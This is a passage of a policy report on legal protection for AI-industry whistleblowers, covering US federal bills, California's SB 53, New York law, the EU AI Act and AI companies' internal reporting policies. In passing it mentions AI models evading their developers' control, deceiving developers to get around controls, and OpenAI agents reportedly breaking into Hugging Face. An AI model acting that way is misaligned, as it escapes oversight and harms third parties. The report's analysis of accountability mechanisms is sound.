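Copying the rule's words would not be enough, because the SEC can act without waiting for an injured employee to come forward, while S. 1792 lets only workers who claim to have suffered retaliation start a case. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on agreements that discourage reports and, separately, a power for the Labor Department to fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation. The ban would need something like that power, or companies could keep using the agreements until someone challenged them.

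The next gap concerns outside testers whom the AI company does not pay, such as academics and volunteers. The company can suspend the account of a tester who finds something embarrassing. According to Gitau and colleagues, researchers at independent evaluation organisations are in a similar position because they often work under an unpaid partnership between their employer and the AI company. S. 1792 would forbid the evaluation organisation to punish its own researcher, but it would not stop the AI company from cutting off her access.

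Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect anyone given access by a company, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. Congress made a comparable change in 2013, when a defence act protected the employees of federal contractors, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the employees of a public company's contractors. The hard part is distinguishing retaliation from ordinary enforcement of the terms of access. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a tester who breaks those terms can fairly lose access, but worry that a company could use them as a pretext for retaliation.

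The last gap is that S. 1792 doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes shares. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Even if a court ignored equity, doubling the cash part would bring the award to roughly a year's full pay for each year out of work. The greater risk is to shares from earlier years that have not yet vested, or that the employee owns but cannot sell without the company's permission. These can be worth several times her annual salary.

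Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back someone's equity because they made a report. Gitau and colleagues would also add equity to the definition of back pay. Neither change would have covered Daniel Kokotajlo, who had made no report when he put his shares at risk.

Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting workers on visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and people who report that a company has broken a state AI law. Luskin would go further and protect people who report that a company has broken its own safety rules, as in the claims that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

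### The defence bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

A narrow bill can wait in committee indefinitely, so its supporters often try to attach it to legislation that Congress has to pass. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

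However, filing an amendment is easy. The *Congressional Record* (2026) lists at least 90 amendments that senators filed to the defence bill on 24 June alone. Each is marked "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate may take it up later, but many such amendments never get a vote.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a much larger proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had also sponsored the House version of S. 1792. The whistleblower section, in the text published by Trahan's office, copies much of S. 1792, including its recipients, remedies and ban on waivers, but it defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law only and drops the category of security vulnerabilities.

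The draft may protect warnings of danger through a cross-reference. It would protect "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' whistleblower law, one of which contains the words "substantial and specific danger". If a court read this generously, an AI researcher would have the same right as a civil servant to report a danger, without having to show that the company had failed to respond, and would be better off than under S. 1792. But those paragraphs protect government employees and applicants for government jobs. A company could argue that its staff cannot make a disclosure "under" a law that does not cover them, so the cross-reference adds nothing for them. The office's own summary, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, supports the narrower reading, since it describes the section as protecting reports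 of "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention danger.

Other parts of the draft would make the narrow reading less harmful. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignored its framework would break federal law, and an employee could safely report the violation. For the largest companies, this would achieve much of what Luskin wants, but it would not help when the framework was too weak to deal with the danger.

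For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize". Her office describes this as raising state whistleblower protections to a national standard, which is true for workers in states with no such law. But if the override covers SB 53's whistleblower rules and courts read the cross-reference narrowly, employees in California would lose their current protection for warnings of catastrophic danger. S. 1792 does not override any state law.

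Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September 2026. It would require developers to design their most advanced products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the bill would protect whistleblowers. Klobuchar also cosponsors S. 1792, so that bill's supporters have an ally in the talks.

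### Objections and replies

S. 1792 met little public opposition at first. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry, though they warned that it might come. They support the bill but also raise some of the objections to it.

One objection is that the standard is vague. A manager who wants to dismiss a difficult employee cannot easily tell whether a memo the employee wrote months ago described a "substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues answer that courts have interpreted that phrase for three decades. This is a fair reply, although judges have interpreted it mostly in disputes about government agencies and would have to adapt it to predictions about software. The reply does not cover the words "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues expect courts to need years to interpret.

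Employers may also fear opportunistic claims. An employee who expects a bad review could send a memo about a danger and then claim her dismissal was retaliation. She would still need to reasonably believe what she wrote, and a poor review from before the memo would help the company prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The bill also offers no reward for reporting. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers awards only when it regulates an industry as a whole.

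The risk would grow if Congress accepted another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals, a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. California already has such a rule. A worker who heard that layoffs were coming could send a warning and be covered by the presumption for three months. The employer could rebut it, and a short gap between report and dismissal already helps the worker under the contributing-factor test. The change may therefore be smaller than it sounds, but it would still help insincere reporters as well as sincere ones.

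The most serious objection is that a law drawn too broadly could let disgruntled employees hand valuable technical information to competitors, a risk Bullock and Arnold acknowledge. They consider S. 1792 safe because it protects reports only inside the company or to government. It also covers only lawful acts, so an employer could argue that it does not protect an employee who steals files. But workers may report to any member of Congress, and the bill does not require them to leave out technical details that the recipient does not need. Congress could add such a requirement without narrowing the kinds of danger that people may report.

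Bullock and Arnold think the bill would place little burden on companies. It would only forbid them from punishing people who lawfully report, and would not require them to run tests, file paperwork or delay a product. This is probably why it has attracted politicians who disagree about regulating AI. Obernolte, for example, had pushed in 2025 for a federal ban on state AI laws.

### Where the bills stand

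Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, shows that it was still there in June 2026 and that only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. The House version, H.R. 3460, went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

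The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, another law firm's commentary, reports that many observers think the bill is unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House because some companies and members of Congress oppose it.

The defence bill has moved furthest. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. This suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version. If so, SA 6115 could reach the final text only if negotiators from the two houses agreed to add it.

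The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. None of its nine divisions is devoted to AI, and the titles on procurement and research contain no whistleblower section. A short clause could be elsewhere, for example in the division called "Other Matters", so it remains unconfirmed whether the bill includes the whistleblower protections.

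The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses. Unless the protections become law through the defence bill before then, S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will expire in committee and SA 6115 will expire with the Senate's defence bill. Supporters would have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over in committee. Obernolte and Trahan circulated their draft without introducing it as a bill, so they or other members can revise it and introduce it in the new Congress.

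## Protection already in law: California, New York and the European Union

While the federal bills are pending in Congress, an AI worker's whistleblower protection depends mostly on where she works. California has a law written for the largest AI developers. New York has a general whistleblower statute, and the European Union has a general directive that also covers breaches of its AI Act.

### What any employee in California may report

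California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It forbids employers from punishing an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that something is illegal and reports it to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to correct it. LawAI reads the section as protecting only reports of illegality.

SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to AI workers by outlawing more of what AI companies do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to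 the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Employees in any role may report a breach of these duties. Suppose a software engineer at a large frontier developer learns that the company skipped a test that its published framework requires. Before 2026 this would only have broken a promise, but it is now illegal, and the engineer can report it without showing that the untested model was dangerous. LawAI considers this expansion of what employees can report to be the law's major success.

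### Dangers that only covered employees may report

A company can also release a dangerous model while fully complying with a weak framework, which leaves its staff with no breach to report. SB 53 protects a warning about such a model only if it comes from a covered employee and concerns a catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. In that incident, a model must also do one of these things:

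- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some large dangers. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify either, and a cyberattack directed by a person would not, whatever its size. That last exclusion probably applies to Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, in which users trick a model into attacking critical infrastructure. An employee there would have a stronger claim to protection for reporting the company's false account of its tests, if that account misstated how the company had followed its framework.

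The law also excludes dangers from lawful activities of the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity but still killed people and damaged others' health.

Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects employers to contest their wording in court. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But a covered employee does not have to prove that 51 people would be hurt, only that the facts she knew gave her reasonable cause to believe it could happen. Safety tests seldom produce an estimate of casualties, however, so she would have to guess what a judge might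 consider reasonable.

The Public Press makes a stronger claim in a table comparing SB 53 with other safety laws, which lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. This is wrong, because covered employees may report a danger before anyone is hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents defined in SB 53 do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

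It is unclear how many employees SB 53 covers. According to LawAI, a broad reading of the definition could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading includes only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Devin Kim, who led work on xAI's research tools, might not have been covered even if SB 53 had taken effect in time for him.

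### Where the reports go

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Both LawAI and Luskin doubt that "federal authority" clearly includes a member of Congress. The law does not expressly protect disclosures to outside evaluators or to the public, even in an emergency in the latter case.

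Large frontier developers must also run an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. Each month, the company must update the employee who made a report on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

The quarterly rule makes it harder for executives to keep a warning from the board. If the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the board should have learned of the warning and the response within about three months.

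LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. SB 53 does not expressly bar them from trying. The law requires the internal process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, even though their duty is to the company and not to the reporter.

An employee who does not trust the internal channel can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The attorney general must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests.

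LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene after a report if the company has broken no law, and no clear power for the Office of Emergency Services to make a company change its behaviour. Both offices can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

### What retaliation costs the company

A covered employee who sues can rely on the contributing-factor test and can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to stop the company from dismissing her. The court must consider whether other employees would become afraid to report, and it must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary orders are among the most valuable protections SB 53 gives workers, because cases like Teresa Chambers' can take years.

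The money she could recover is less certain. Luskin points out that SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, believe that a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages. The law's text gives this view some support, since it adds its remedies to those available under other state laws.

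The fines for retaliation are small. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework. Retaliation is not one of the violations that carry the $1 million penalty, although Greenberg Traurig lists that penalty among the costs of breaking the whistleblower rules. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but only if the employee is willing to bring one.

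SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, much as the SEC rule does for reports to that agency. But the Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention taking back equity. An agreement that took back departing employees' shares if they publicly criticised the company might still comply, as long as it let them report to managers and officials.

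### How the bill became narrower

The bill's early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The expert panel that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after he vetoed a broader AI bill, SB 1047, had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before Newsom signed the bill, limited the new protections to covered employees.

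The committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It is not publicly known who asked for the whistleblower changes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

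Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' concern about trade secrets seriously. LawAI thinks the narrower version should produce better-informed reports, because the people who work on critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk.

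LawAI's point supports listening to safety staff, but it does not justify letting a company fire anyone else who gives a reasonable warning. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes uninformed warnings. SB 53 protects reports to managers, colleagues with authority and government officials, but not leaks to the press, which weakens the argument about secrets. The attorney general must also weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing a report on.

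Wiener has called SB 53 "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports, and that they cover contractors too. A California health care law protects even patients who report unsafe conditions. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

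Employees who are not covered may still be protected by California's public-policy exception to employment at will. Luskin argues that this exception already gives AI workers significant rights without the burdens of SB 53, although courts elsewhere have read the exception narrowly.

### Which companies exceed the threshold

The rights that SB 53 creates apply only if the employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. xAI has probably since become one too, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates, such as xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

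Anthropic was not on the list. In December 2026 its chief science officer published figures on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Since some of those models were among the most capable in the world, the threshold no longer reliably identifies the most advanced systems.

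The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold.

SB 53's duties to publish and to report incidents cover only frontier models, those above the computing threshold. Its whistleblower chapter protects warnings about any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size, as long as a frontier developer makes it. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, the chapter therefore protects covered employees who warn of catastrophic risk from a smaller one. If it has not trained such a model or started to, its staff are protected only by section 1102.5 and the public-policy exception. Outsiders cannot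 easily check which applies, because AI companies usually keep their computing figures secret.

SB 53's threshold has already left out one serious event, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Wiener considers that omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold. He said Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, although the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

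Even with a lower threshold, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Without such deception, OpenAI would have had no duty to report, so there would have been no failure to report for an employee to expose. A covered employee could still have warned that the agents posed a catastrophic risk.

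The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

### New York's general statute

New York Labor Law Section 740 covers current and former employees and individual contractors in every industry, regardless of how much computing power a company used. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the statute, which has applied in its present form since January 2022. Covered workers may report anything they reasonably believe to be illegal, or to pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that a serious threat to one person can be enough.

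Before 2022, workers in New York generally had to show both a broken law and a danger to the public to be protected. Courts routinely dismissed claims when the violation had not endangered the public, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. The legislature changed the statute mainly to help people who report offences such as tax evasion. It also removed the need to identify a broken law, the part of the change that matters most for warnings about AI.

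Workers may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes any member of Congress. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. They can skip this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act. Under this rule, employees like the two who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring could go to a regulator once the executives had refused to slow the tests.

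Section 740 also protects a worker who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it. This could make it unlawful for a company to punish a safety reviewer for refusing to approve a release, though the company could still find someone else to approve it.

The New York worker has some disadvantages in court. The statute does not include the contributing-factor test, and an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds. If a judge finds that a claim had no basis in law or fact, the worker may have to pay the employer's legal fees. But she has two years to sue and a right to a jury. She can recover lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which might include equity, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The civil penalty is at most $10,000, as in California.

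### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's frontier AI law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes an earlier draft that would have banned retaliation and set penalties of up to $10,000 per employee. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such section, which Davis Polk, another law firm, calls a notable difference from California's law.

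The RAISE Act still helps whistleblowers indirectly by adding legal duties whose breach they can report. From January 2027, large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A worker protected by section 740 can report a company that breaks these rules. The RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53, but section 740 covers reports of danger at any company, whether or not it meets that threshold.

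As a result, a contractor who tests models in New York has broader protection than one who does the same work in San Francisco. But many safety staff at the leading companies are in California, where New York's statute would probably not cover them.

### The European Union

The EU's main whistleblower law is Directive 2019/1937, which sets minimum standards that each member country must write into its own law. Article 87 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies the directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

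The directive protects a wider group than California or New York does. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' workers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work because of someone else's report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 lacks this protection for colleagues and relatives, because both partners in a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area.

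Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and normally respond within three months. A worker may instead report directly to a public authority, but may go public only under further conditions. Both the company and the authority must keep the worker's identity confidential, with limited exceptions.

The directive's rule on proof favours workers more than the contributing-factor test does. A worker has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

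In principle, the directive protects a narrower range of reports. It covers breaches of EU law and acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules, but not dangers that involve neither. In practice, the AI Act reduces this problem by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". An employee who believes her company has released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can report a breach of that duty. The duty presumptively applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, so it could cover Claude models that SB 53's publishing duties do not.

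The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use the tool to report suspected breaches, and can write in any official EU language. They can remain anonymous and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox.

The directive did not apply to reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, a person who used it was protected only if the report also concerned another area of EU law that the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The proposal did not change Article 87, so protection for reports about the AI Act should still have started in August.

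For most people who build frontier models, the EU's legal protection may matter less than its tool for reporting to the AI Office, because they work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can report a model sold in Europe, but if her employer fires her, she would probably have to rely on American law. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, which is also outside the EU.

### Use so far

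It is too early to measure how these laws work in practice. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual count of reports from covered employees, whose reports are confidential. Until then, only lawsuits would be visible, and none of the OpenAI and xAI disputes is known to have produced a claim under SB 53. The EU's protection for reports about the AI Act is only four months old.

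SB 53 could also face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to the Public Press. Striking down all of SB 53 would remove both the rights of covered employees and the safety duties whose breach other employees can report. It would not affect section 1102.5 or New York's section 740, which are general employment laws.

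## The companies' case for internal reporting and confidentiality

AI companies generally accept that staff should be able to raise concerns, and California and the EU already require some companies to provide a channel for doing so. The companies prefer to hear a warning first and keep its technical details inside the company.

### Why companies want to hear warnings first

OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its current whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, that safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of research and launches, because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". Suppose a researcher finds that a filter for questions about weapons fails when a user mixes two languages. The engineer who built the filter might confirm the fault and fix it the same day. A regulator would first need someone to explain the filter, and would probably end up asking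 the company.

Research on other industries gives some support to the case for internal reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign page, *AI Companies*, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and to face fewer major lawsuits. This may be partly because well-run companies encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study concerned misconduct, which is usually easier to recognise than a dangerous model.

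Leaks are the companies' second concern. People can use a detailed account of how a safeguard fails to get around it, and a description of how a company trains its models could save a rival months of work. The worst loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires several people to approve access, and monitors its systems for unusual activity by staff.

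Anthropic restricts some information even among its own employees. It used to share its complete risk reports on its models with all staff who had regular clearance. In July 2026 it changed its rules so that only a group of at least 200 employees must receive the complete version. It said some information could be important to judging the risk but too sensitive to share widely as the company grew. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means fewer people can notice a mistake in the company's reasoning.

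A researcher who isn't sure she is right will be more willing to tell colleagues that a launch looks unsafe if she expects her message to stay inside the company. Managers who fear leaks put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings. But unexplained dismissals can also make people cautious. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", NPR reported.

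OpenAI also defends those dismissals by arguing that rules on sensitive information must apply to safety staff as they do to everyone else. Safety staff see unreleased models and known weaknesses, so an exemption would cover some of the people who could do the most damage by leaking. OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, and makes no exception for safety work.

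The argument is sound, but a lot depends on what counts as "unauthorized". Tomek Korbak's job, for example, included talking to METR. A company can fairly punish someone in that position for sharing too much only if it has made clear what they may share.

Confidentiality is also a weaker reason to restrict reports to government than to restrict leaks to the press or to friends at other organisations. OpenAI itself tells staff that they may report to any outside authority, including Congress, without first notifying the company.

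### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, is public and covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contractors should normally report to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. Anyone covered can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous reporter but can exchange messages with them through the service.

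The company protects reports made in "good faith", which it defines as a reasonable belief. It forbids retaliation, which it defines broadly enough to include isolating someone for raising a concern, but the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who received a poor review after raising a concern would therefore have to persuade the company that the review was not honest.

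OpenAI handles reports of misconduct, which includes breaking the law or company policy, differently from safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In retaliation cases, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation ends.

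OpenAI defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. This is much broader than the catastrophic risks in SB 53, and it does not require that anyone broke a rule. But the company does not treat its review of these concerns as a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or refer it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

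This procedure suits problems that executives have not heard about. It is less useful to employees like the two who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The compliance team could find that the appropriate executives had heard the warning and decided to go ahead, then close the matter without judging whether that decision was right.

### Anthropic's policy

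In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), separate, unpublished policies cover other kinds of misconduct. The published policy is for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an external reporting service.

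At Anthropic, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan's conduct. Under the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

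Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must notify the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk.

Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its commitments doesn't cover dangers that break none of them, just as many whistleblower statutes don't cover lawful dangers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. An employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy is too weak may therefore have to criticize it under her own name.

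### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed that they had whistleblowing policies but had not published them, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not read who could use the channels, who investigated reports, or how the companies protected people who reported concerns.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) tried to fill this gap by asking companies in a questionnaire whether their policies allowed anonymous reports and limited the protection of contractors. The answers are useful, but outsiders cannot check them against an unpublished policy. An employee also cannot easily show a lawyer what the company promised if she has to ask for the policy first, and asking might attract attention.

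### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign on 30 July 2025, when OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025).

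The campaign rates companies on a scale of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including details such as who may report, who investigates and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the channel works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many reporters later left the company. No AI company had reached Level 2 when AIWI compiled its ratings.

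Companies can publish their whistleblowing policies and case statistics without giving up the confidentiality they care about. AIWI points out that a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. Heineken, Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. When there are few cases, the statistics could help colleagues guess who made a report, but a company can reduce that risk by combining categories or years.

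The ratings measure openness, not quality. AIWI gave OpenAI Level 1 for its original three-page policy from 2024 and also criticised the policy at length, objecting most to the role of OpenAI's legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same objection, noting that the team receiving reports would also respond to them on the company's behalf.

AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The compliance team now coordinates reports, safety concerns have their own category, and people who report know roughly when to expect an answer. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the campaign.

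AIWI still found that OpenAI's policy does not show how independent the compliance team is from executives, and gives reporters no way to appeal. It also found no commitment to several SB 53 requirements, including monthly updates to reporters and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

AIWI has been more positive about Anthropic, which it credits with publishing its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later, though it does not require companies to publish these policies. AIWI also praised Anthropic as the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its whistleblowing channel. But AIWI's December 2025 assessment was preliminary, and it still had questions about the legal basis of the protection and exactly which outsiders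 are covered.

### Whether staff trust the channels

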